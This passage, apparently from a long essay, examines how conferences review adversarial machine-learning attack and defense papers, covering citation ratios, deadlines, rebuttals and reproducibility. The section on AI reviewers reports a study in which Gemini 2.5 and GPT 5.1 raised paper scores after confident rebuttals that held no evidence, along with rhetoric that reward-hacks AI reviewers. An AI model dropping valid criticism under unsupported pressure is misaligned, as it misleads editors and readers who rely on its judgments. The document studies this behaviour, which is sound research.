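The paper concludes that security conferences favor attacks, while several leading AI conferences are more open to defenses. Citation counts cannot show this, because they do not include the papers that conferences rejected. Let *S* be the number of submissions of each kind, *r* the share that conferences accept, and *k* the share of accepted papers that the surveys cite. For attacks (*A*) and defenses (*D*),

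$$\frac{\text{cited attacks}}{\text{cited defenses}} = \frac{S_A}{S_D}\times\frac{r_A}{r_D}\times\frac{k_A}{k_D}$$

Only the middle factor would show a difference in acceptance. If researchers sent security conferences 210 attack papers for every 100 defense papers, and the conferences and surveys treated both alike, the ratio would still be 2.10. NeurIPS could have a ratio of 0.82 and still accept defense papers at a lower rate than attack papers, if it received many more defense papers.

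Some of the paper's explanations for the imbalance concern what gets submitted rather than what gets accepted. For example, companies often keep their defenses secret, and a university team can demonstrate a weakness more easily than it can redesign a product.

The ratio of attack to defense papers also depends heavily on which surveys are included. A survey of attacks that work without access to a model's internals cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, about models with proven robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Across all 16 surveys, counting duplicates, there are 1.40 attack papers per defense paper. Without the first survey the ratio falls to 1.10, and without the second it rises to 1.92. The second survey may also explain part of the difference between venues, if most of its 162 defense papers appeared at AI conferences.

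The paper acknowledges that its counts measure how surveys represent the field, not everything researchers produce. It also considers the objection that a young field may need more attacks, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. It answers that the gap between attacks and defenses widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed.

### When reviewers distrust every defense

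Carlini worried that conferences accepted too many broken defenses, but Eykholt and colleagues think they reject too many defenses on suspicion alone. They say so many defenses have been broken that reviewers assume any new one has had too little testing. Authors cannot run enough additional tests in the short review period to change the reviewers' minds, so the conference rejects the paper. Eykholt and colleagues write that this leaves authors "unmotivated to improve defenses".

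They give two examples from ICLR 2020. In the first, a reviewer called the defense "merely a clever version of gradient masking" that only made attacks harder to design. In the second, a reviewer told the authors to follow the community's guidelines and run adaptive attacks. The authors had already done so and asked how to design a better attack, but nobody replied. ICLR rejected both papers.

The second case fits the complaint better, since the authors had nothing specific to respond to. In the first case, the reviewer may have been right, because the problem they named was well known and had affected most of the defenses in the ICLR 2018 audit. Eykholt and colleagues do not judge whether either defense worked, and they selected the two rejections themselves, so these cases cannot show how often this happens.

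The model can include this problem. Let *f* be the chance that reviewers mistake a strong test for a weak one and reject the paper. Strong testing now pays when

$$p > \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of weak tests. If they never reject a strong test, strong testing is worthwhile for any *p* above 0.1. If they wrongly reject half of the strong tests, *p* must be above 0.2. If they are equally suspicious of all tests, so that *f* equals *d*, the right-hand side is 1 and strong testing is never worthwhile. Authors therefore have no reason to test hard if reviewers trust every defense or trust none. Stricter reviewing helps only if reviewers can tell strong tests from weak ones. Carlini could be right, and so could Eykholt and colleagues, if reviewers often accept weak tests and also often reject strong ones.

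Eykholt and colleagues also argue that reviewers are much easier on attacks than on defenses. Their main example is a 2023 USENIX Security paper about evading a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker is a staff member, such as a doctor or nurse, who has full access to the detection model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker knows only part of the access log, and the success rate for hiding the extra requests the attack needs falls from 100% to 25%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even this part contains about 24,700 requests a week, while a physician would observe about 140. They say the paper is typical, but it is the only one they examined in detail.

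By one count, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security accepted 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers on adversarial examples in 2023. The count covers all accepted papers, not only those that surveys cite, but it excludes rejected papers. One of the four defenses was presumably AI-Guardian, which IEEE S&P accepted that year despite its impossible results. If so, reviewers at these conferences were not always too suspicious of defenses.

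### Acceptance rates at ICLR

ICLR publishes its rejected submissions too, so researchers can calculate acceptance rates by topic. Wang and colleagues used software to sort the 2,558 submissions from 2020 into 99 groups, based on how similar their titles, abstracts and keywords were. The "Black-Box Adversarial Attacks" group had the highest acceptance rate, at 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the whole conference.

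This may be only weak evidence that reviewers like attack papers. Wang and colleagues do not give the size of the group, but 53.33% is 8/15, so it may have contained only 15 papers. A group of 15 papers with an ordinary chance of acceptance would do at least this well about once in 40 times, so among 99 groups of that size, two or three would do so by luck. Wang and colleagues also give no acceptance rate for defenses to compare it with.

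González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, covered a much larger set of 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. They mapped the abstracts by similarity and saw no systematic differences in acceptance between subfields. Their "Adversarial" category of 870 papers combines attacks, defenses and adversarial training. If attack papers had an above-average acceptance rate and defense papers a below-average one, the category's overall rate could hide the difference.

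*Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title Achieve a 45% Acceptance Rate?*, published on besthub.dev, uses a keyword count to report ICLR 2026 acceptance rates of 16.3% for "security", 13.5% for "backdoor" and 10.8% for "poison". ICLR accepted 27.4% of all submissions that year. This source is weaker than the two studies, and the same keywords can describe an attack or a defense.

Researchers could settle part of the question by labeling several years of ICLR submissions as attacks or defenses and comparing their acceptance rates. A lower rate for defenses would not prove that reviewers are biased, because the rejected defenses may have had worse tests. Comparing attacks and defenses with the same review scores would help, but it could detect bias only in the final decision and would miss any bias in the scores themselves.

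## How deadlines limit the testing

Authors have to stop testing by the conference's submission deadline, and reviewers then have a few weeks to check the result. Months pass before publication, and by then a company may have replaced or withdrawn the model the authors tested.

### The authors' deadline

A fixed deadline can turn a short delay into a long one. The ICLR 2026 deadline was September 24, 2025, and ICML, the next of the three largest machine learning conferences, closed submissions on January 28, 2026, with no exceptions. Authors who needed three more weeks in September for an adaptive attack, about as long as Tramèr and colleagues spent on each defense, could submit without it or wait 18 weeks. If there is a 10% chance each month that a rival publishes the same idea (an invented figure), the risk of coming second is 7% over three weeks and 35% over 18 weeks. Posting a preprint,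 which both conferences allow, can reduce that risk, but it makes the claim public before the adaptive attack has been tried.

Adaptive attacks are probably among the first tests that authors drop when a deadline is close. They can start only when the defense is finished, and every late change to the defense requires a new attack. Tests with human attackers need even more preparation because researchers have to recruit participants. A standard set of attacks, by contrast, can run overnight without supervision.

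Authors can also leave out experiments that they have time to run and would consider worthwhile. Google offers authors an AI tool that comments on drafts before submission. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the tool's feedback. Those authors had been close to submitting without these experiments, even though they still had time to run them. The figure covers all of machine learning and only authors who answered the survey, and it does not show whether the new experiments were demanding.

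### The reviewers' weeks

ICML's 2026 reviewers had four weeks to review five or six papers, and the conference did not allow reduced loads. Even a reviewer who did nothing else for twenty working days would have had at most four days per paper. Four days is enough time to notice an impossible graph, but not to rebuild a defense and design an attack against it.

ICLR's reviewers may have even less time for each paper in the current cycle. ICLR scheduled 82 days between the 2027 submission deadline and the decisions, down from 120 days the year before. Submissions rose from about 20,000 to 60,000, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the Symposium on Theory of Computing. To match the number of reviews per paper in 2026, ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers instead of 18,000, or would have to assign each reviewer about 13 papers instead of four. These are upper estimates,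 because ICLR rejects some submissions before review and authors withdraw others.

### Models that change before publication

Researchers who test a commercial language model usually reach it through the company's servers, so they lose access when the company retires it. An attack paper submitted to ICLR in September 2025 received its decision four months later. If the company had retired the model by then, the researchers could not have run another test on it for a reviewer, and nobody else could have checked the original success rate, even with complete code.

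Rapid model turnover affects slow tests most. A team that spends three months recruiting people to attack a model may finish with results on a model that few people still use, while an automated attack gives a result within days. Once a model is gone, researchers also can't repeat the measurements or try later attacks on it for comparison. They can avoid the problem by testing models with downloadable parameters, which they can keep, but the results may not apply to the commercial systems that most people use. None of the audits described so far measured how often models disappear before publication.

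### Evidence from structural biology

The best causal evidence that competition makes researchers rush comes from outside AI. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how much detail the experiment could resolve.

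Hill and Stein analyzed 20,434 structures. They used facts known before each project began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how many citations the result would get. They called this prediction the project's potential and compared projects at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th.

University and company labs were 3.8 percentage points more likely to face a rival team on high-potential projects, from a base of about 6%. They finished these projects about two and a half months faster, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

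Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to study. Adjusting for protein size, a rough guide to difficulty, reduced the gap by only about 10%. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover many kinds of protein, not to publish first. Only 19% of these groups' structures led to a publication, compared with 83% for the other labs. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how high-potential projects differed from low-potential ones in each group.

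| | University and company labs | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

If difficulty affects both groups equally, the last column measures the effect of competition. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, because structural genomics groups may also compete a little.

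They then ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was very unlikely. The group told that a rival was very likely also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks and 5% to 10% lower on repeating the main experiment and on running additional ones. Surveys in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, gave broadly similar results, but none covered computer science. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed the wider survey, and respondents may not act as they say they would.

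Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### A model of competition for priority

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help*, studied the same pressure in a computer simulation. The simulated scientists differed in how much data they collected for each study. Larger samples made a study more likely to detect a real effect but took longer to collect, so a rival was more likely to publish first. Each new generation tended to copy the most successful scientists. Sample sizes shrank over the generations when publishing first brought larger rewards. Tiokhin also describes the simulation in the essay *What institutional reforms will make science more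 efficient and reliable?*.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A small study takes two months and has a 50% chance of finding a real effect, while a large one takes four months and has an 80% chance. The table gives the average number of findings a scientist gets credit for in a year.

| Conditions | Small studies | Large studies |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals and no setup time | 3.0 | 2.4 |
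| Two months of setup before each study | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Setup, and a 10% chance each month that a rival publishes first | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| The same, but second place earns 80% of the credit | 1.40 | 1.45 |

The second and fourth rows show two changes that helped in the simulation. One was to add a fixed amount of work to every study, such as registering its plan in advance. This hurts scientists who run many small studies. The other was "scoop protection", a policy at some journals of publishing a result even if someone else has just published the same one.

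Larger rewards for negative results made the simulated research worse. Small studies often miss real effects, and the simulation rewarded negative results equally whatever the sample size, so scientists could gain by running many weak studies. This would not apply in the same way to authors who publish an attack on their own defense, because a weak test usually makes a defense appear to work. A negative result requires a successful attack, which other people can check. Authors could still abuse the reward by inventing weak defenses in order to break them.

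Some experimental evidence also supports the mechanism. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) found that competing players gathered less information.

### Whether these findings apply to attack and defense papers

Hill and Stein name three conditions for their results to hold in another field:

- Researchers agree on which projects are promising, so that several teams choose the same ones.
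- Finishing second costs them something.
- Extra time reliably improves the work.

The first condition probably holds for attacks on well-known models, since every team can see when a company releases one. It is less likely to hold for a defense based on an unusual idea.

The penalty for being beaten to publication is hard to judge in security research. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biology teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. The penalty could be larger at security conferences, because reviewers often mention novelty when they describe how they judge papers.

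The third condition holds only if authors spend the extra time on stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break thirteen defenses, which suggests that steady work would have exposed many of the weaknesses. But authors could instead spend an extra month improving the defense's score on the same weak test. For automated attacks, a team with enough money can make up for some of the lost time by using more computers, so its budget may matter more than the deadline.

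Conferences also have a common deadline, unlike the settings of both studies. A structural biologist can publish as soon as the work is ready, so each extra week of checking raises the risk that another team will publish first. A team that finishes a month before a conference deadline gains nothing by submitting early and can use the month for testing, but a team that is a week late is delayed by months. The deadline therefore allows more testing in the first case and encourages less in the second, so the figures from biology cannot be used to estimate how much conference deadlines weaken security tests.

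### Other review calendars

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each have one submission deadline a year. Large security conferences have often had several, which shortens the wait for authors who need more time, and some have let reviewers ask for a major revision instead of rejecting a paper. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, may also give a "revise" decision, which gives authors time to change the paper before the final decision. A revision period could give authors time to run an adaptive attack if a reviewer asks for one. But IEEE S&P, a security conference, accepted Sabre despite its impossible results, so a security venue's calendar doesn't guarantee that the papers it accepts are sound.

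The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions at any time, so researchers can finish their tests before submitting and lose only the time the tests take. They can still present their work at a large conference, because the NeurIPS (2026) journal track includes 64 TMLR papers. At least two of these propose defenses, one that detects poisoned training data and one that detects malicious prompts.

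Rolling review relaxes the authors' deadline but doesn't give reviewers more hours. The simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, a journal without annual deadlines, and none of the paper's reviewers checked the code. One of them apologized, citing "pressures of time". The team hired an outside reviewer to check the code instead.

None of the audits compares how well defenses from the different systems survive a new attack. The closest evidence comes from Abad and colleagues' sample of backdoor defenses, in which researchers publishing at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker somewhat more often than those publishing at AI conferences. But this measures how broadly researchers tested their defenses, and the two groups of conferences differ in their reviewers and traditions as well as their calendars. A better comparison would take defenses of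 the same type and year from each system and give one team of auditors the same amount of time to attack each.

### Limits on the number of submissions

Some conferences now limit how many papers an author may submit. ICLR's limit of 20 affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. ICLR says even 20 is not a reasonable number.

The stricter rule, which limits newcomers to one paper without a qualified reviewer among the co-authors, could matter more. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no such reviewer, and about 40% of those had authors with more than one such paper. The rule would therefore have affected up to 8% of all submissions. ICLR acknowledges that the rule may lead newcomers to offer authorship to qualified reviewers who did not contribute.

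The call for papers also asks experienced authors for their "slow science" rather than the same kind of project done in half the time. Authors who ignore this request face no penalty unless they exceed the limit of 20.

STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, went further and limited each author to five papers for 2027. It also publishes every submission, partly to discourage "unfinished drafts rushed to meet the deadline", and requires a video of the authors explaining their work. The video adds a fixed amount of time to every paper, as setup does in the simulation, but much less.

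STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665 submissions, so the number doubled despite the limit, although it might have grown even more without it. Most STOC papers contain proofs rather than experiments, so even if the rules improve those papers, they may do little for papers whose claims depend on the strength of an attack.

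## What rebuttals change

Poor testing before submission would matter much less if reviewers' requests for better tests usually exposed bad evidence during the rebuttal. The largest dataset on the question, collected by Kargaran and colleagues, covers more than 19,000 ICLR papers and 74,000 reviews. The conference's website shows only a reviewer's latest score, so they saved the original scores when ICLR released the reviews in 2024 and 2025, and later compared them with the final ones.

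### Scores before and after

During the ICLR 2025 rebuttal, reviewers left 75% of their scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered about 1%. Most papers had four reviewers, so about half of all papers ended with a higher average. ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average rose, but only 7.8% of those whose average stayed the same. By these figures, about 88% of the accepted papers had raised their average during the rebuttal.

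A higher score helps a paper only if its competitors gain less. The average score across all papers rose from 4.78 to 5.15, so a paper that stayed at 5.0 went from above average to below it. Kargaran and colleagues therefore ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttal. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal were replaced by others afterwards. Because ICLR accepted a little over 30% of submissions in those years, the team estimates that rebuttals helped roughly one accepted paper in five.

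This estimate uses rank as a stand-in for acceptance. Nobody observed which papers ICLR would have accepted without a rebuttal, and area chairs do not simply follow the ranking. The ranking changed even more in the top 5%, where over 40% of the papers dropped out of that group, but most of those would probably have been accepted either way.

An older study, *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019), found a different pattern in reviews from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a large conference on language processing.

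| | ACL 2018 | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores raised | 6.3% | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| Scores lowered | 6.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Scores unchanged | 87.3% | 81.3% | 75.5% |
| Acceptance rate of papers that gained | 49.8% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Acceptance rate of papers that lost | 7.2% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Acceptance rate of unchanged papers | 22.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

(The acceptance rates are not exactly comparable. Gao and colleagues counted a paper as gaining if at least one reviewer raised a score, while Kargaran and colleagues used the paper's average.)

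ACL reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them, but ICLR reviewers in 2025 raised about 17 scores for each one they lowered. ACL authors wrote one reply to each review, averaging about 300 words. ICLR authors can upload a revised paper and continue the discussion for weeks, which gives them more chances to persuade a reviewer. The conferences also differ in field, period and rating scale, so the longer discussion may not explain the difference in score changes. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an estimate that score changes affected the decision on only 6.6% of ACL 2018 papers.

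The ICLR data also include a soundness score, which reflects the reliability of a paper's evidence more closely than the overall rating does. When reviewers raised their overall rating in 2025, they changed the soundness score only about 12% of the time. This gives little sign that most of these reviewers had come to see the paper's evidence as stronger, although soundness has a coarser scale and some reviewers may not bother to update it.

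### Whether rebuttals cause acceptance

The gap between 55.7% and 7.8% may overstate the benefit of rebuttals, because the two groups differed before any author replied. Papers whose scores rose had started with an average of 5.21, compared with 4.30 for papers whose scores stayed the same. Authors also often give up on weak papers. They replied to 96% of the reviews whose scores later rose, but only 66% of those whose scores stayed the same.

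An invented example shows how such differences can produce a gap. A conference receives 1,000 borderline papers and 1,000 weak ones, and its area chairs ignore rebuttals completely. They accept 60% of the borderline papers and 5% of the weak ones. Reviewers raise the scores of 70% of the borderline papers and 20% of the weak ones. The results are:

- Of the 900 papers with raised scores, the area chairs accept 420 borderline and 10 weak ones, or 48%.
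- Of the 1,100 papers with unchanged scores, they accept 180 borderline and 40 weak ones, or 20%.

Papers with raised scores are accepted more than twice as often, although the rebuttal had no effect on any decision. The actual gap is larger, and rebuttals may well cause some of it, but the acceptance rates alone are not enough to tell how much.

Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, tried to separate the effect of the reply from the circumstances around it. They removed the scores from about 73,000 ICLR reviews from the same two years and had a language model guess each score from the text. When a review read more favorably than its score, the reviewer later raised the score 31.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% when it read less favorably. Some reviewers were apparently close to a higher score before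 they saw the reply.

The team then predicted which scores would change, measuring performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the initial reviews reached 0.747, and including the exchange between reviewer and authors raised this to 0.804. The exchange added some information, but less than the initial reviews provided. Most of the reliable predictors in the exchange indicated that a rebuttal would fail.

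Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to label replies from a sample of 4,000 papers and looked for successful strategies. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague defenses with unchanged ones. But bare statements of agreement or disagreement were associated with higher scores almost as strongly as evidence was (coefficients of 0.19 and 0.23, each varying by about 0.1 between runs), so the analysis can't establish whether reviewers gave evidence any extra weight. The initial score and the other reviewers' scores were both better predictors than any strategy.

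*AgentReview* (2024) simulated peer review with language models as authors, reviewers and area chairs, and found that decisions hardly changed when the discussion phases, including the rebuttal, were removed. It suggests that either first impressions persist or all papers improve together and keep their ranks. The second explanation does not fit ICLR, where ranks changed a lot. Simulated reviewers are also weak evidence about human ones.

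### How reviewers influence each other

Reviewers see each other's reviews at about the same time as the authors do, so they may change their scores for reasons unrelated to the rebuttal. At ICLR 2025, many scores rose within an hour of the reviews' release, before most authors could have written a considered answer.

Scores also moved closer together. The average gap between two reviewers of the same paper fell from 1.46 to 1.33 points, or about 9%. It fell by 48% for papers that ICLR chose for talks, 16% for ordinary accepted papers and 6% for rejected ones. Part of this pattern comes from how papers are selected. If three reviewers give a paper 8 and the fourth raises a 5 to an 8, that change both removes the disagreement and improves the paper's chance of being chosen for a talk.

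At ACL, Gao and colleagues found that the best predictor of a change in a reviewer's score was how far it was from the average of the other reviewers' scores. They predicted whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same, and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three outcomes equally. A model that always predicted no change reached 0.301. A model using only the authors' reply reached 0.336, one using only the reviewers' scores reached 0.526, and one using both reached 0.540. The reply mattered a little more for borderline papers.

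The original paper called this influence "peer pressure". In *Additional Notes*, a later clarification, Gao, Eger and colleagues concede that the term may mislead, because a reviewer may have learned from a colleague's arguments instead of just following the majority. They propose an experiment in which some reviewers see only their colleagues' scores and others see only the comments.

The difference matters for robustness papers, where one reviewer in four may understand the test. If that reviewer explains that a defense masks the gradient, the other three should lower their scores. But ICLR reviewers hardly ever lower a score, so such explanations are either rare or seldom have this effect. Conformity could also lead the expert to raise a low score toward the others'.

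An area chair can still act on the expert's objection even if the scores don't change. NeurIPS reports in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that, after the rebuttal, area chairs sometimes presented evidence of serious problems that the reviewers had missed, but it does not give the number of cases.

### The score reset at ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 came close to testing what happens when reviewers' changes of mind do not count. On November 27, 2025, ICLR learned that a software bug had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Somebody had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, and outsiders were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. The bug may have been exploited since November 11, when discussion began. ICLR therefore froze the discussion, restored the original reviews and scores, and gave every paper a new area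 chair.

ICLR later wrote that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and concluded that its approach had worked. It published no figures for the comparison.

Even a close match would not show that rebuttals are unimportant. The new area chairs read the authors' replies and the reviewers' comments, and ICLR asked them to work out how the discussion would have ended. If they did this well, they would have accepted roughly the papers whose scores the reviewers were about to raise. A close match could also arise because the original reviews determine most decisions and rebuttals add little, and the reset cannot show which explanation is right.

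The freeze also came several days before the planned end on December 3. In earlier years authors and reviewers were busiest near the deadline, so the area chairs may have had to guess the result of many unfinished conversations. A clean test would have required ICLR to hide the replies from a random half of the new area chairs, and the affected authors could reasonably have called that unfair.

### Which new tests fit into a rebuttal

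Kargaran and colleagues report that the most common complaints about experiments at ICLR concern weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) and poor reproducibility. Except for those about reproducibility, most of these complaints lead to requests for a wider range of experiments. Researchers who propose a defense can often respond within days by running an automatic attack such as AutoAttack on another dataset or model.

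A new adaptive attack usually takes longer. Even the specialists in the 2020 audit may have needed almost three weeks of work per defense. That would fill nearly all of ICLR's 2026 rebuttal period and far exceed the five days at NeurIPS. Authors at ICLR could also fairly object that such an attack goes beyond the limited experiments reviewers may request.

Authors also need to leave reviewers time to read their replies. The ICLR 2025 rebuttal period opened on November 12. Reviewers raised their scores after nearly a third of the first replies sent between November 18 and 24, and less often after earlier or later ones. This does not prove that timing matters, because the early replies may have been for papers with very low scores. But an author who replies in that window has 6 to 12 days to run new experiments.

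Discussion activity peaked on November 25 and 26, near the original deadline, and an extension added little. A reviewer who receives a new attack result on the last day can read the number but can hardly check how the authors got it. Reviewers took part in the discussion for only about half of the reviews. Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that reviewers get almost no credit for carefully revising a review after a rebuttal, so most do the minimum under deadline pressure. Zhong did not measure this.

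How much a new test should change a reviewer's mind depends on how likely it is to miss a real weakness. Let *p* be the chance that a defense is robust before the new test, and *m* the chance that the new attack fails even though the defense is weak. If the attack always fails against a robust defense, the chance that the defense is robust after a failed attack is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m}$$

The table uses invented values of *m* and sets *p* at 20%.

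| New test in the rebuttal | Chance of missing a real weakness | Chance that the defense is robust after the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack with the same blind spot as the earlier ones | 90% | 22% |
| Adaptive attack written in a hurry | 70% | 26% |
| Careful adaptive attack | 25% | 50% |

Only the careful attack should change the reviewer's opinion much, but in all three cases the authors report that they ran the attack and the defense held. A non-specialist reviewer may reward all three equally. The hurried attack may be the most misleading, because the authors can then write that they tested against an adaptive attacker.

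A successful attack leaves the authors with even less time. They can admit that the defense fails, narrow the claim, or repair the defense and attack it again. The dispute over Sabre took more than two months, far longer than any of these rebuttal periods. A reviewer who asks for a stronger attack without specifying it doesn't help much. In the ICLR 2020 case, the authors asked how to design one and got no answer.

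Rebuttals suit attack papers better than defense papers. Authors who kept the target model's responses can rescore them with a stricter judge without running another attack. On most models, they can also quickly send the plain requests as many times as they sent the jailbreak prompts. Both tests make the reported success rate more reliable, and neither requires a new method, so a reviewer can ask for them and expect an answer within a week if the target model is still available.

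### Whether promised experiments appear

When authors run out of time, they can promise to add an experiment to the final paper. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to find commitments in replies to ICLR 2025 reviews and check whether authors kept them. They found 84,739 commitments in 7,192 papers, or 11.8 per paper, and judged that authors left about 24% unfulfilled. Missing experiments or comparisons were the largest category, at 28.1% of the unfulfilled commitments. These figures imply about 0.8 missing experiments or comparisons per paper.

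At EMNLP 2024, another conference on language processing, authors made only 4.1 commitments per paper, but the share unfulfilled was similar, at 27%.

The ICLR estimate is less solid than its size suggests, partly because the instructions to the model count "We have added" and even deferrals to future work as promises. An author who wrote that a new table was already in the revised paper would therefore be counted as making a promise.

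The sample also includes papers that were not accepted. ICLR accepted 3,703 papers that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, so at least 3,489 of the 7,192 had no final conference version. Researchers whose paper was rejected have little reason to finish its ICLR revision, and may have added the experiment to a version for another conference, so the rate for published papers could be lower than 24%.

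The checking itself is a bigger problem. Chen and Gurevych compared language models with human answers on a sample of commitments, and the three models they tested were 74% to 78% accurate. Suppose a checker is right 75% of the time, both for kept promises and for broken ones, and authors have really broken a share *u* of their promises. The share it reports as broken will be

$$0.75\,u + 0.25\,(1-u) = 0.25 + 0.5\,u$$

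A checker that mistakes 25% of kept promises for broken ones would report a 25% broken rate even if authors had kept every promise. Real checkers probably make mistakes at different rates on kept and broken promises, so this does not show that the true rate is close to zero. But the measured rate of 24% is too close to the error rate to establish how many promises authors break. Human judges did not agree well either, with 73% accepting the reference answers, partly because many commitments are only half fulfilled.

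Unfulfilled promises also aren't necessarily dishonest. Chen and Gurevych point out that authors have little time between acceptance and the final version, and that some run the promised experiment but get a negative or inconclusive result. They recommend reporting it anyway. For a defense, a negative result may be a successful attack, which is what readers most need to know. The audit did not examine robustness papers separately, so nobody knows how often authors omit such results.

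Authors whose papers are rejected may also drop concessions they made in rebuttals. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed 25 papers through their reviews and resubmissions. Authors often made partial concessions to ethical criticism in the rebuttal that were missing from later versions. One author described the resubmissions as "mostly similar", with changes like "adding another table" and "more metrics". These cases are few and concern ethics, but extra tables and metrics would broaden a paper without necessarily making its conclusion more reliable.

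### AI reviewers and unsupported replies

Some reviewers now use language models to write their reviews, with or without permission. ICML 2026 detected AI-written text in about 1% of reviews despite a ban, according to Zhong. The AAAI conference added one openly AI-written review to each paper in its first round for 2026. If language models also judge rebuttals, authors may be able to persuade them to drop valid criticism.

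Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested how AI reviewers respond to rebuttals, using 100 papers from ICLR 2025 split equally among papers chosen for talks, papers chosen for shorter highlights, other accepted papers and rejected papers. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed each paper, then received a confident reply that contradicted their criticism but contained no new evidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 with GPT 5.1. Scores rose for more than 80% of papers and fell for none, and rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

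Part of the change in a second score may come from chance, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI reviewers rescored papers that had been rewritten to present the evidence more favorably. Papers that first scored 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those that first scored 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Chance alone would not easily explain the effect of the confident replies, since papers of every quality gained points and none lost any.

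Wang and colleagues did not compare these replies with ones that contained real evidence, so their experiment does not show whether the models could tell the two apart. Both models are older than the best ones now available, which may be harder to persuade. Human reviewers have not taken the same test, and the ICLR data on bare agreement and disagreement are too uncertain to show that human reviewers would do better.

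A defense paper's authors could reply without evidence that the existing attacks were adaptive, a claim Sabre's designers wrongly made in their paper. An AI reviewer that accepted such a reply would withdraw the one objection that might have led to a better test. The reviewer could more easily reject the reply if the conference required authors to name the attack, explain how they had adapted it to the defense and supply the code, because it could then check for each item before changing the score.

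## Checks and corrections after acceptance

A careful adaptive attack rarely fits into a rebuttal, so most weaknesses that the designers and reviewers missed can come to light only after acceptance. Other researchers can then check a paper in three ways:

- They can rerun the authors' code and compare the output with the paper.
- They can reimplement the method from its description and repeat the tests.
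- They can test the claim with a new attack.

A defense can do well when people rerun or reimplement it and still fail against a new attack. Suppose the designers multiply a classifier's scores by 200, as in the earlier example of gradient masking, and report 85% accuracy on 1,000 images under a gradient attack. An evaluator runs their code and also gets 850 images right. Another researcher trains a new classifier from the paper's description, multiplies its scores by 200, reimplements the attack and gets 846 right. An auditor then divides the scores by 200 before calculating the gradient, and the designers' classifier gets only 120 right.

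Let acc(*f*, *a*) be the accuracy of model *f* under attack *a*, with *a*₀ for the designers' attack and *a*₁ for the auditor's. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \min\{\text{acc}(f,a_0),\ \text{acc}(f,a_1)\} = 12\%$$

Rerunning the code measures acc(*f*, *a*₀) again, so the upper limit stays at 85% however often it is repeated. Reimplementation can expose a mistake that is in the code but not in the paper, like the one in Sabre's test. Reimplementation didn't help here because the paper described the multiplication.

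### Rerunning code from security conferences

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to reproduce results from machine learning papers at four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS). Their sample was 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 in which researchers trained a model and reported its performance. Many of these papers apply machine learning to other security tasks, such as detecting malware, so the results are not specific to attacks on AI systems or defenses against those attacks.

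The team looked for each paper's code in the paper itself, on the authors' websites and through search engines. They spent at most an hour getting each artifact to work and at most ten hours training a model. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

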